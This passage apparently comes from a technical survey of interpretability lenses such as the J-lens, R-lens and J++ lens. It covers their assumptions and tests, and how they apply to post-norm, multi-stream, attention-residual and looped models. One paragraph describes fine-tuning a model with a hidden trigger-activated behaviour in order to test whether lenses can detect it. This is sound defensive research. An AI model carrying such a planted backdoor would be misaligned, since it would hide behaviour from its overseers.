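Opposite effects can cancel when the lens averages gradients across prompts. Suppose a direction for sarcasm raises the score for "good" by 1 in half of all prompts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. The average effect is zero, so the lens misses the direction even though it affects the score on every prompt. A single prompt can also dominate the average. If nine prompts have a gradient of 0.1 and a tenth has a gradient of 50, the mean is 5.09, about fifty times the typical value. Gurnee and colleagues found that the Jacobians were sometimes heavy-tailed in this way. Using medians instead of means made little difference on Sonnet 4.5, but it could matter on another model.

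Fitting the lens twice, on separate sets of prompts, shows whether a few extreme prompts control the readout. It wouldn't reveal the sarcasm problem, because the opposing effects would cancel in both averages. To check for that, a researcher can apply several single-prompt Jacobians to the same activation and see whether they produce similar words.

The second assumption is that first-order effects are enough. This can fail when later layers saturate, and averaging the gradients doesn't always help. Suppose a number $x$ in a middle layer is always close to −1 or +1, and later layers turn it into $\tanh(5x)$. A regression line through the data has a slope of about 1, but the average gradient is only about 0.0009 because the curve is nearly flat at both points.

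If $x$ were Gaussian, the average gradient would equal the regression slope, by Stein's lemma. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses a similar argument to connect the J-lens to the best linear readout, with error terms for nonlinearity and for non-Gaussian activations. Those errors may be large in practice. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues describe the activations that the lens picks out as "spiky" and non-Gaussian.

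Nanda sees the difference from regression as a strength. Regression predicts what the final layer will contain when the current activation represents basketball, so it also picks up related ideas that later layers have yet to compute. The J-lens uses an infinitesimal change, which does not shift the operating point of the later nonlinearities, so its readout should stay closer to the current contents of the activation. For the same reason, it misses saturated effects like the one above. One can measure the error on a new model by adding a vector of realistic size at layer $\ell$ and comparing the actual change in the final layer with the change that $J_\ell$ predicts.

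The third assumption, that each concept has its own token, comes from how the lens scores words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains that the lens compares the activation with one direction per token. On a transcript about blackmail, the top readouts for Sonnet 4.5 included the fragments "black" and "ext". Nanda expects the same problem with numbers, because many models split 22 into two tokens but probably represent twenty-two as one concept.

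Anthropic's partial remedy is a "template lens" covering about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude writes short passages that stop just before the word would appear. The researchers average the model's activations at those stopping points and find the direction that best separates this average from those for other words. With this lens, "blackmail" showed up directly in the same transcript. But the lens can only detect words on its list, and it shares some of the tuned lens's problems because it is built from activations at points where the word is about to appear.

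### What the comparison on Claude measured

Gurnee and colleagues also tested the J-lens on six sets of prompts that the tuned lens had handled poorly, including multi-step questions, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. Each prompt involved a known but unstated intermediate concept. A lens scored a hit if the concept appeared among its top $k$ tokens at any layer, and they combined the scores over a range of values of $k$. The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step questions and on passages that evoke an unnamed concept, and substantial on the other four sets.

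The score counts hits and ignores false positives, so a lens that surfaced the right word alongside fifty irrelevant ones would score almost as well as one that surfaced only the right word. This matters when users don't already know what the model is thinking. Nanda expects many false positives in practice and recommends the lens mainly as a source of hypotheses.

The causal tests are stronger evidence. On multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the hidden concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the corresponding logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. On three sizes of Claude model, swapping one concept's direction for another's also changed the answer to match the new concept more often with the J-lens than with either of the other lenses.

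These results don't show that the advantage comes from correcting the coordinates. Nanda points out that versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position only mildly outperform the logit lens, so most of the measured gain comes from including later tokens. If mismatched coordinates were the main obstacle, the restricted version should have kept most of the gain. But the scoring may hide part of the benefit, because a concept found in a late layer counts as much as one found early, and the logit lens already works in late layers. According to Nanda, the Anthropic team inspected readouts by eye and found that even the restricted version gave better ones than the logit lens in earlier layers.

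Two statistics show where the J-lens's noisy early readouts end. The first is the excess kurtosis of the token scores, which measures whether a few tokens stand far above the rest. It is near zero in the early layers, as it would be for random scores. The second is how many dimensions the lens's token directions occupy. In early layers they collapse into a small part of the residual stream, which leaves little room to tell concepts apart. On Sonnet 4.5, both rise at around layer 38. (The paper numbers layers from 0 to 100, so this means 38% of the way through.)

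Neither statistic needs labelled prompts, so a researcher can find the starting point on a new model instead of assuming it. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, takes its main reading depth, two-thirds of the way through the model, from the Anthropic paper and uses it for every model. It also reports results across all layers, which shows how much the choice of depth matters.

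### Why did Qwen and GPT-2 give different results?

Nanda reproduced the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from another company, but the results on intermediate reasoning steps differed from those on Claude. Given "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model might first work out "France" and then "Paris", or it might combine a general sense of Frenchness with the idea of a capital city, without any intermediate step. In the second case, swapping "France" for another country should be about as effective as swapping "Paris" for another city. On Claude, swapping the country worked much better in the relevant layers, which supports a real intermediate step. On some of the Qwen prompts Nanda examined, the two swaps worked about equally well. So the J-lens finds useful concepts on Qwen, but a word in its readout is weaker evidence of a separate reasoning step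 there than on Claude.

The hobbyist who tested GPT-2 got much worse results. The J-lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 tested layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. At the one exception, the median ranks were nearly equal, at 221 and 220. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the J-lens gave the token a median rank in the thousands.

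A coding error is unlikely. With $J_\ell$ set to the identity, the code reproduced the logit lens exactly, as it should. The gradients also matched the measured effects of tiny changes to the network, with an error below one part in a million. Both tests are worth repeating on any new model. The gradient test needed 64-bit arithmetic because GPT-2's late-layer activations are so large that 32-bit rounding errors hid the effects of the tiny changes.

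The amount of data is also a weak objection. The first fit used only 30 sequences, compared with Anthropic's 1,000, but refitting on 150 barely changed the result, and ten sequences were enough on Sonnet 4.5.

The choice of test matters more. The hobbyist measured how well each lens recovered the next token. On Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens is also the worst of the three lenses at this, even though it does best at finding hidden concepts. Its worse result on GPT-2 therefore doesn't contradict Anthropic's claim. GPT-2 is also the model family where the logit lens works unusually well, so there was little for the J-lens to correct.

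A second test is harder to dismiss because it scored tokens further ahead, which the J-lens is supposed to capture. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the J-lens was worse by 8 to 9 nats at each of five distances, a factor of roughly 3,000 to 8,000 in probability. Information about upcoming words ought to fade with distance, so this constant gap may reflect badly calibrated probabilities more than missing information. On GPT-2 medium, the gap grew from 5.0 nats for the nearest token to 7.3 for the furthest. These gaps are smaller than those on GPT-2 small, although the hobbyist took the result as a sign that the J-lens gets worse with scale.

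The number of positions the lens skips at the start of each sequence made a large difference on GPT-2 small. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) explains that Anthropic's code skips the first 16, which attract unusual amounts of attention and have atypical activations. The average early-layer rank improved from 8,320 with none skipped to 1,937 with 16 skipped and 408 with 32 skipped. The J-lens lost at every layer even then, but its rank was still improving at the last setting tried. Skipping early positions made no meaningful difference on Sonnet 4.5, so this setting needs testing on each model.

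The two misleading scores from the previous section also involved the J-lens. GPT-2's output bias makes the J-lens look better than it is, as it does the logit lens. Without the bias, the correct token's median rank under the J-lens at the first layer worsened from 2,759 to 40,992. A random ordering of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give an average rank of about 25,000, so the lens was ranking the correct tokens worse than chance, which noise alone wouldn't do.

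The other misleading score came from the pruned lens, a J-lens that kept only the largest 1% of the entries in $J_\ell$. The hobbyist hoped this would reveal a cleaner structure, but the surviving entries traced back to two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions. So the largest entries in a Jacobian aren't necessarily the most meaningful.

The GPT-2 experiment is a good reason not to use the J-lens for next-token prediction on that family. It doesn't settle whether the lens could find intermediate concepts in those models, or whether models that small have many. Small size alone probably doesn't rule out useful readouts. *The Jacobian lens*, an online course page, demonstrates the lens on Qwen3.5-0.8B and describes reading middle layers that were illegible with the logit lens. But a demonstration is weaker evidence than a controlled test, and this model is still more than twice the size of GPT-2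 medium.

### The R-lens and the early layers

Gurnee and colleagues offered two explanations for the noisy early readouts. The early layers might contain nothing that the model could put into words, or the lens might fail to read what is there. The R-lens, which appeared in August 2026, tests the second explanation. It keeps the J-lens's averaging and readout and changes only how gradients pass backwards through the network. Its developers suspected that errors build up in the gradients as they pass back through the many layers between the final layer and an early one.

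The R-lens's rules come from layerwise relevance propagation, a method that divides an output among the inputs that produced it, so that the shares add up to that output. Ordinary gradients don't do this. Many feedforward blocks use the SiLU function, which multiplies a number $z$ by the S-shaped curve $\sigma(z)$. At $z=-2$, the output is −0.24 and the slope is −0.09. Multiplying the slope by the input gives +0.18, which has the wrong sign. The R-lens treats $\sigma(-2)$, which is 0.12, as a constant and uses it in place of the slope. Multiplying 0.12 by −2 gives −0.24, the true output.

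Gated feedforward blocks also multiply two numbers. For 3 × 4, each number's slope times its value is 12, so the two shares add up to 24, twice the output. The R-lens halves each share. For normalisation, the total is too small. Doubling a vector leaves its normalised version unchanged, so the exact Jacobian times the vector is zero. The R-lens treats the divisor as a constant, which restores the missing share. It doesn't change attention's backward pass, and none of its rules affect the model's output.

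The developers' examples show concepts appearing much earlier:

| Token being read | Concept | First layer with R-lens | First layer with J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sushi" | Japan | 2 | 14 |
| "Jordan" | basketball | 4 | 20 |
| "aganst" (misspelled) | against | 4 | Never |
| "Verona" | Italy | About 5 | Never |

The developers also ran broader tests modelled on Anthropic's prompt sets. The R-lens put the hidden concept in its top ten more often than the J-lens on every model except the smallest standard model and the smallest mixture-of-experts model. The advantage grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and several parallel residual streams. This fits the idea that errors accumulate across layers, since larger models usually have more of them. Part of the gain on some mixture-of-experts models may come from tuning, because the developers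 tried several values for an extra constant.

The developers conclude that the early layers contain readable concepts and that the J-lens was failing to find them. The readouts alone can't establish this, because the R-lens's matrix includes the average effect of every later layer. If those layers turn "sushi" into "Japan", the matrix may do the same, and the lens would then read "Japan" from an activation that only represents the word "sushi". Nanda's argument that tiny changes keep later processing out of the readout also applies less well here, because the R-lens's rules are designed to account for a function's whole output, not just its response to a tiny change.

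An ablation experiment provides better evidence. On 30 multi-step questions, the developers removed each lens's direction for the hidden concept and measured how much the model's accuracy fell. Removing the R-lens direction lowered accuracy the most on nearly all the models. When they removed directions only in the first half of the layers, this held for all but the two smaller mixture-of-experts models. So the directions affect the answer, even in early layers. But they may not represent the concept, because removing a "Japan" direction that overlaps with "sushi" would also lower accuracy. Removing the direction for another word related to sushi, such as "rice", would be a useful control. The experiment also edited the second-to-last token of each prompt, so it didn't test the early readout on "sushi".

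The probe evidence is weaker. The developers trained probes to tell apart ten items in a category, such as ten famous athletes, and found the earliest layer where accuracy reached at least 99%. The R-lens first found the concept closer to that layer than the J-lens did. But a probe can tell athletes apart by their names, before the model has retrieved anything about their sports. On landmarks, the R-lens found the concept earlier than the probe did, so the probe doesn't mark the earliest possible layer.

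One of Anthropic's experiments, which took its measurements without a lens, suggests that something changes in the model itself around the layer where the J-lens starts to work. The researchers replaced a country's name with a blend of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers of Sonnet 4.5, the activation followed the blend smoothly, but from about layer 38 it snapped to one country or the other. So both explanations are probably partly right. The J-lens's backward pass adds avoidable noise, at least in larger models, but the early layers also hold content that hasn't yet settled.

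### Clustering positions before averaging

The R-lens still gives every position an equal say in the average. The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey announced in Anthropic's October 2026 update, tries to deal with positions that disagree. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, an algorithm sorts the activations at each layer into eight clusters of similar vectors. Each cluster $i$ gets its own average Jacobian $J_{\ell,i}$, and the lens adds these together with learned weights:

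$$J_\ell^{++} = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\,J_{\ell,i}$$

The clusters group token positions, so one prompt can contribute to several of them. The weights come from labelled questions with a known intermediate step. For example, if a question asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the lens should show "heart". The J++ lens also uses the R-lens's backward pass and filters out tokens that often appear for no good reason.

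The method still produces one matrix per layer, and reading an activation doesn't involve choosing a cluster. If a direction means opposite things in two kinds of context, the weights can favour one meaning, but a single matrix can't give both. According to Ayonrinde and Lindsey, the weights mostly discard clusters with poor readouts. The method therefore deals well with noisy positions but only partly with directions whose meaning differs between contexts.

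Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens reveals intermediate concepts more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. The J++ lens is fitted on labelled questions about intermediate concepts, so a fair test should use a different kind of task. *The logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026), a survey of lens variants, points readers to WorkspaceBench, a benchmark for comparing them.

Petrowitsch and colleagues ran a test far removed from the fitting questions. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to show a hidden behaviour when a trigger appeared in the prompt, then used each lens to turn the changes in the weights into words. In one case, the trigger made the model talk about whales. The table shows the best rank of any whale-related word, first in a list combining all layers and then in a typical layer.

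| Lens | Rank in combined list | Median rank across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 28 | 48 |
| J-lens | 43 | 7 |
| J++ lens | 1 | 2.5 |

The J-lens did better than the logit lens in a typical layer but worse in the combined list, because it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers. Someone looking for words that recur across layers would have noticed those unrelated words first. Running the lens on unrelated text and listing its most frequent top tokens would reveal them.

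The J++ lens ranked a target word higher than the logit lens did in all 12 of the paper's settings, and higher than the J-lens did in 11. Results were mixed when the researchers decoded differences in activations instead of weights. All the tests used one model, with a single training run for each hidden behaviour. Besides clustering, the J++ lens differs from the J-lens in its backward pass and its use of labelled questions, so clustering may not explain the improvement. Fitting an R-lens on the same text, with no clusters or labels, would show how much of the improvement comes from the backward pass alone.

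## What if the model has no single additive residual stream?

All the lenses so far read one running vector to which each layer adds an update. Most models still work this way, but some developers have replaced the design because the alternatives predict text slightly better. *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) compared otherwise matched models with 1.5 billion parameters. Validation perplexity was 9.48 with the standard design, 9.25 with several streams that mix, and 9.26 when each layer could choose among earlier outputs. Post-norm, an older design, also breaks the running sum.

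### Models that rescale the stream after every layer

A standard transformer is pre-norm. Each block normalises a copy of the stream before reading it and leaves the stream itself alone. The original transformer of 2017 was post-norm, which means that it normalises the stream after every addition:

$$h_{l+1} = \text{norm}_l\big(h_l + F_l(h_l)\big)$$

Here $F_l$ is a single attention or feedforward block. The normalisation subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its spread $\sigma_l$, multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale $\gamma_l$ and adds a learned constant. The logit lens applies only the last normalisation, so it skips all the rescaling between layer $l$ and the output.

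Skipping normalisations can change which token the lens reports. In the toy model with tokens A and B, ignoring the mean and the constants, suppose the state at a middle layer is (1, 3). Three normalisations remain, and each doubles the first coordinate relative to the second. With no further updates, the final state would be in the ratio 8 to 3, which favours A. The lens applies only one normalisation, so it gets 2 to 3 and reports B.

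Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) faced this problem in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* with Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine whose network is a 15-layer post-norm transformer with one token per square. Their version of the logit lens sets all later updates to zero, as the ordinary one does, but keeps the later normalisations and recomputes the mean and spread for the shortened calculation. They removed the learned constants, which might align coordinates between layers or encode habits about chess. This choice mattered little, because keeping the constants changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

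Chess is an unusually good positive control because a readout is a set of move preferences, so it can be tested by playing games. In a tournament between layers, the readout from the network's input had an Elo rating of 351. The rating rose to 993 at layer 5, 1,082 at layer 10 and 1,670 at layer 13, and the full network reached 2,268. The readouts would not improve like this if they had lost the board position.

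The extended lens also found 8,648 puzzles that a middle layer solved but the final output got wrong. In 63% of them, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention block, when the lens had only one feedforward block left to skip. Mismatched coordinates are therefore unlikely to explain those cases. The lens results also suggested that late layers favour safe moves, and steering the network against that preference recovered 71.7% of the puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues point out that a tuned lens is poorly suited to finding such cases because its training penalises disagreement with the final output.

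Additive attribution, which splits the final score into a share for each block, needs a similar repair. For one fixed input, the final state is still a sum, but every later normalisation rescales each term:

$$h_L = \sum_k c_k \odot u_k + \text{constants and centring terms}, \qquad c_k = \prod_{j \ge k} \frac{\gamma_j}{\sigma_j}$$

Here $u_k$ is the output of block $k$, $\odot$ multiplies matching coordinates, and the embedding is a further term that passes through all the normalisations. Leela also multiplies the old state by a constant before each addition, which adds a factor to $c_k$. Attribution that uses the raw outputs $u_k$ gives each block the wrong share.

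A model labelled "post-norm" can still have a single additive residual stream. OLMo 2, for example, normalises each block's output before adding it to the stream, so the stream remains a plain sum. An ordinary logit lens suits that design, provided that any attribution uses the normalised outputs.

### Several streams that mix

Hyper-connections replace the single vector with $n$ parallel streams, usually four. The state at each token becomes a matrix $X_l$ with one row per stream, and the update is

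$$X_{l+1} = H^{\text{res}}_l X_l + (H^{\text{post}}_l)^\top F_l\big(H^{\text{pre}}_l X_l\big)$$

The read weights $H^{\text{pre}}_l$ combine the streams into one input for the block, and the write weights $H^{\text{post}}_l$ set how much of the block's output goes to each stream. The mixer $H^{\text{res}}_l$ is an $n \times n$ matrix that moves content between streams. In manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), the version in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the mixer has no negative entries and each of its rows and columns sums to 1. This constraint stops the signal from growing as it passes through many layers.

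The logit lens has no obvious input in a model with $n$ residual streams, because the unembedding takes a single vector. A lens can merge the streams the way the model does after its last layer, but those weights may be wrong for an earlier layer. Attribution also has to follow each block's output through all the later mixing matrices. The model computes these matrices from the current activations, so editing a stream can change how the streams mix afterwards.

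One quantity does still accumulate in the usual way. Since each column of the mixer sums to 1, mixing moves content around without changing the total across streams. If $s_l$ is the sum of the streams and $w_{l,i}$ is the write weight for stream $i$, then

$$s_{l+1} = s_l + \Big(\sum_i w_{l,i}\Big) F_l\big(H^{\text{pre}}_l X_l\big)$$

This looks like an ordinary residual stream with a variable weight on each update. It could be a good starting point for a lens if the model merges its streams with equal weights. But content with opposite signs in two streams would cancel in the sum, even though a block that reads only one of those streams would still receive it. The constraint also holds only approximately in practice, and Liu, Zhang and Li (2026) note in *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* that the errors can accumulate over many layers.

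### Are the streams interchangeable?

If all the streams held the same information, a tool could read any one of them. In *Ablate and Rescue* (March 2026), Peng, Rai and colleagues tested whether they do, using a four-stream mHC model with 781 million parameters that they trained and released. They borrowed the experiment's design from genetics, where researchers disable a gene and then see whether restoring it, or adding a substitute, brings back the lost function.

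They first ran the model normally and saved its streams and mixing matrices. Next, they set two streams to zero at one layer and measured the KL divergence between the normal and damaged predictions. Finally, they restored one of the two from the saved run and measured how much of the divergence disappeared:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{D_{KL}\text{ with one stream restored}}{D_{KL}\text{ with both streams removed}}$$

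The table gives the average recovery across layers.

| Streams removed | Recovery from restoring the first | Recovery from restoring the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84.40% | 58.69% |
| 0 and 2 | 80.61% | 74.78% |
| 0 and 3 | 71.14% | 66.45% |
| 1 and 2 | 58.47% | 81.10% |
| 1 and 3 | 66.56% | 82.42% |
| 2 and 3 | 72.80% | 71.51% |

Every entry is above 58%, so the streams overlap a great deal. But they aren't equally useful. When streams 1 and 3 were both missing, restoring 3 recovered 82.42%, while restoring 1 recovered only 66.56%. These two streams had looked alike on centred kernel alignment, which compares the geometry of two sets of activations but ignores rotations. Two streams can therefore score as similar while storing their content in different coordinates, so a lens could succeed on one and fail on the other.

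Peng and colleagues kept the saved mixing matrices fixed throughout. This isolated the content of the streams but also prevented the damaged model from adjusting its mixing as it would in normal use. The model is also weak. It passed their check that it knew the answer on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts, so they measured changes in the whole prediction instead of accuracy. The ranking of the streams may be specific to this model, but one counterexample is enough to show that similarity scores can't establish that streams are interchangeable.

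### How much do the streams mix in a large model?

A later study, *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives more reason for optimism about tools that read one stream at a time. It examined DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 43 layers and four streams, and compared each mixer with the identity matrix, which would leave every stream unmixed. The mean absolute difference between their entries was 0.046 in layers 0 to 21 and 0.009 in layers 22 to 42.

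These averages cover all 16 entries, so they make the mixing look smaller than it is. Because the rows and columns sum to 1, an average deviation of 0.009 means that each stream receives about 1.8% of its content from the others at each mixer, compared with about 9% in the early layers. Each layer has two mixers, so layers 22 to 42 contain 42 of them. If each mixer exchanged 1.8% evenly among the streams, a stream would keep only about half of its original content by the end.

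The model hardly depends on this late mixing, though. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the mixers in layers 22 to 42 with the identity, perplexity rose by 1.9% and the average score on six benchmarks didn't fall. Doing the same in layers 0 to 21 raised perplexity by 41%. So treating each stream as an ordinary additive stream is a reasonable approximation in the later layers. In the early layers, a tool needs to include the mixers, but it could probably use one fixed matrix for each, because replacing each early mixer with its average over many tokens raised perplexity by only 0.2%.

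Smaller models also show little mixing. Liu and colleagues found mixers close to the identity throughout a 28-layer mHC model with 0.75 billion parameters. In *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning*, Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026) added streams to OLMo 2 models whose original weights stayed frozen. Some mixers drifted towards the identity during training, and fixing all of them at the identity improved the test loss. Those models had first learned to work with a single stream, so they are weaker evidence about models trained with several from the start. They also show that a fine-tuned model can have a different number of streams from the base model it is named after.

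Even when streams mix little, a tool may not be able to use the same stream at every depth. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, blocks in the first half of the network read mainly from streams 0 and 1, which had the largest read weight at 32 of 44 blocks. In the second half, streams 2 and 3 had the largest weight at 36 of 42. A probe on stream 0 could keep detecting a concept at depths where most blocks read little from that stream. The streams also hold different content, with an average cosine similarity of 0.404 across pairs, where 1 would mean that they point the same way. According to Zhao and colleagues, earlier work on models with 120 and 360 million parameters found that a single stream dominated, so this problem may not have come up for a tool developed on a small model.

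Other developers have simplified the mixing. Zhao and colleagues list Tencent's Hy4-preview, which uses four-stream "identity" hyper-connections, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has four branches with data-dependent gates. If the mixer is exactly the identity, each stream is a separate running sum, and attribution requires only the write weights.

### Adapting a gradient lens to DeepSeek-V4-Flash

On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the R-lens needed a change because the mixer depends on the state it mixes. A tiny change $dX$ in the streams therefore has two effects:

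$$d\big(H^{\text{res}}X\big) = H^{\text{res}}\,dX + \big(dH^{\text{res}}\big)X$$

The first term carries the change forward through the existing mixer, and the second comes from the change in the mixer itself. The developers froze the mixing coefficients when they fitted the R-lens, which removed the second term from the backward pass. They also froze the weights that route tokens to experts.

Freezing the mixers is a plausible simplification, because replacing early mixers with their averages has little effect. The R-lens performs much better than the J-lens on this model, but it also changes several other parts of the backward pass, so the comparison doesn't show how much the freezing contributed. Fitting the lens with and without frozen mixers on the same prompts would isolate that contribution.

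### Layers that choose among earlier outputs

Attention residuals go further and drop the running sum. The model stores the embedding $v_0$ and the output $v_i$ of every block, and block $l$ builds its own input from them:

$$a_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i}\,v_i, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i} = 1$$

The weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ come from a softmax that compares a learned query for block $l$ with each stored output. One block might take 70% of its input from the embedding, while the next takes 5% from it and most of the rest from a recent layer. The vector $a_l$ feeds only block $l$ and isn't carried forward through the network, so a logit lens applied to it decodes only the mixture that block $l$ receives. An alternative is to combine the outputs available so far, using the model's weights for its final output, rescaled to sum to 1. This leaves out the outputs of later blocks, much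 as the ordinary logit lens does, but it is a new tool and needs its own positive controls.

Additive attribution is easier to adapt. The final vector is a weighted sum of stored outputs, so if the final normalisation's divisor is held constant, each output's direct contribution to a token's score is its weight times the score it would produce alone.

Storing every output uses a lot of memory, so larger models use a block version. It adds up the outputs within each group of consecutive layers and lets later layers select among the group totals. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), each group spans four transformer layers. Outputs still add up in the ordinary way within a group, but a lens can't extend that sum into the next group.

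The most prominent released model with this design is Kimi K3, which has 93 layers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and lists attention residuals as one of its two main architectural updates. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, compares the change to DeepSeek V4's use of mHC and says it is the only new component not meant to improve efficiency.

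Interpretability tools have had little testing on such models. Fireworks AI, a company that serves open models, reports fitting the J-lens to Kimi K3 and recovering words associated with the final output before the model wrote them. This is encouraging, but the lens may only be detecting the upcoming answer, so questions with a known intermediate step would be a harder test. The choice of activation also matters, because a gradient taken at $a_l$ covers only what block $l$ does with its input, whereas a gradient at a stored output also covers every later layer that reads it.

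The weights record how much each layer takes from each earlier one, but a pattern in them isn't always something the model learned. In *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, Javadov (2026) tested whether the weights can be used to interpret a model, using two models with 0.6 billion parameters. One had learned its attention residuals in training. The other was an ordinary Qwen3 model that he loaded through the same code, with a preset rule for these weights, so they contained nothing the model had learned. They still showed a clear pattern, in which layers took an average of 84% of their input from the current group. Anyone who plotted these weights without knowing their origin could have mistaken the rule for a finding about the model.

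On the trained model, large weights didn't reliably mark important connections. Javadov removed one source at a time, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell on a simple lookup task. Feedforward blocks took 60% of their input from the current group and 23% from the embedding, but the log-probability fell by 6.38 when the embedding was removed and by only 1.25 when the current group was removed. The most recently completed group supplied 9 to 10% of the input, and removing it had no detectable effect. Other sources may have compensated, so the test measures how much the model relies on a connection, not whether the group holds information. The study covers one small trained model and one synthetic task, but its results are a good reason to test a connection by removing it before treating its weight as an explanation.

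### Checking the residual path

The sum-reconstruction check shows whether the standard update rule holds. On a single prompt, record the embedding and the output of every attention and feedforward block, add them together, and compare the total with the vector that enters the final normalisation:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\big\| h_L - \big(h_0 + \sum_k u_k\big) \big\|}{\| h_L \|}$$

On a standard model, the error should be close to zero. 32-bit arithmetic is best, because 16-bit rounding alone can produce a visible mismatch. The earlier logit lens test, which compares the lens's last-layer readout with the model's output, can't replace this one because it checks only the model's final step, so it can pass on every design in this section.

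| Design | What reproduces the final state |
|---|---|
| Pre-norm | The plain sum of outputs |
| Post-norm | Each output rescaled by every later normalisation, plus constants and centring terms |
| Hyper-connections | Each output times its write weights, passed through the later mixers and the final merge |
| Attention residuals | Each stored output times its weight in the final choice |

A large error can come from recording activations at the wrong point rather than from an unusual residual path. Gemma multiplies its embeddings by a constant before the first layer, so a script that records them before this scaling will report a mismatch even though the model is additive. A script will also report a mismatch if it records a block's output before the model normalises that output. If correcting the recording point brings the error down to rounding level, a lens can treat the stream as additive.

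Even if the error is small, the model may carry a second state alongside the stream. González-Martínez and colleagues propose a design with an ordinary additive stream and a separate memory that every layer reads and writes. The stream passes the check up to the last layer, but the model then reads from the memory once more before the unembedding. Removing a layer's output from the stream would still leave a copy in the memory.

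You can tell how many states a model has from its code, by looking at what the main loop passes from one layer to the next. A standard model passes a tensor with axes for prompt, token position and coordinate. Hyper-connections add an axis for the streams, and attention residuals pass a growing collection of outputs or group totals. The extra axis may not cause an error, because the usual matrix multiplication acts on the last axis and will unembed four streams just as it would one. A script that then takes the first result would report stream 0 without any warning.

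If the model has several streams, removing each one at several depths shows whether the output changes. It also helps to remove them in pairs, because in the 781-million-parameter model one stream could often make up for much of another's absence. The effect should be measured on more than one kind of task. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the two largest write weights at each block of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, went from 85.44% to 85.41%, but the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 95.75% to 58.15%.

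## What changes when the model is recurrent?

A recurrent model applies the same weights repeatedly and passes the result of each run to the next. A looped transformer does this over depth, running the same layers several times on each token before it predicts the next one. Models such as Mamba and RWKV do it over the text, passing a running state from each token to the next. This state carries information from earlier tokens, as attention does in a transformer.

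Some recurrent models run the same layers several times. This makes it easy to record the wrong pass through a layer, and it puts some layers too far from the output for a lens to read. Others keep a running state, which can hold information that a tool built for the residual stream misses.

### Two lenses on the same block of Huginn

Huginn is a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, released in 2025. It has two opening blocks, a core of four blocks that can run any number of times, and two closing blocks known as the coda. With 16 passes through the core, each token goes through 68 blocks. The core starts from random noise and receives the opening blocks' output at the start of every pass.

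In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for step-by-step arithmetic inside this loop. They decoded each block's output with the logit lens and with a "coda lens", which runs the output through the model's closing blocks before unembedding it. The table shows the top five tokens for two of the core blocks.

| State | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the first core block | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
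| Output of the fourth core block | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

The same pattern held across 100 questions. At the fourth block, nearly all the coda lens's top tokens could begin a number, and almost none of the logit lens's could. In normal use the coda receives only the fourth block's output, so its poor results on the first block's output aren't surprising. Lu and colleagues conclude that researchers have to test a lens on each layer separately. Plotting one lens across all 68 blocks produces large regular swings, which could look like the model repeatedly changing its prediction.

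Lu and colleagues then examined 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly, using the best block for each lens. On a question such as 2 × 3 + 1, step-by-step reasoning should make the 6 readable before the 7. But both numbers rose in the rankings within the first few passes, and the final answer didn't rise later than the intermediate result. They say this gives little evidence of hidden step-by-step reasoning, but they don't rule it out.

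Experiments on small looped models show that intermediate steps are sometimes easy to find. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained a four-layer block that runs eight times. Each prompt listed the links in a ring of 16 nodes in shuffled order and asked which node lay a given number of steps from a starting node. Linear probes found the intermediate nodes one after another, a few layers apart, although training never rewarded the model for representing them. Activation patching showed that the answer depended on these representations. In an ordinary 32-layer transformer that also learned the task, probes found none of the intermediate nodes in the first 25 layers, then all of them within a few layers. Looping therefore doesn't prevent a tool from finding intermediate steps, and a looped model like this one would make a good positive control.

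The token positions a researcher reads also matter. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) compared two small looped transformers that follow chains of relations between entities. One kept the current entity at the position where it would write the answer, and the logit lens decoded it there with perfect accuracy. The other stored each intermediate entity at the position of the relation that produced it, so successive entities appeared at different positions along the prompt. Lu and colleagues read only the last position of each prompt. If Huginn spreads its arithmetic across positions, they would have missed it.

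### Giving every pass its own layer number

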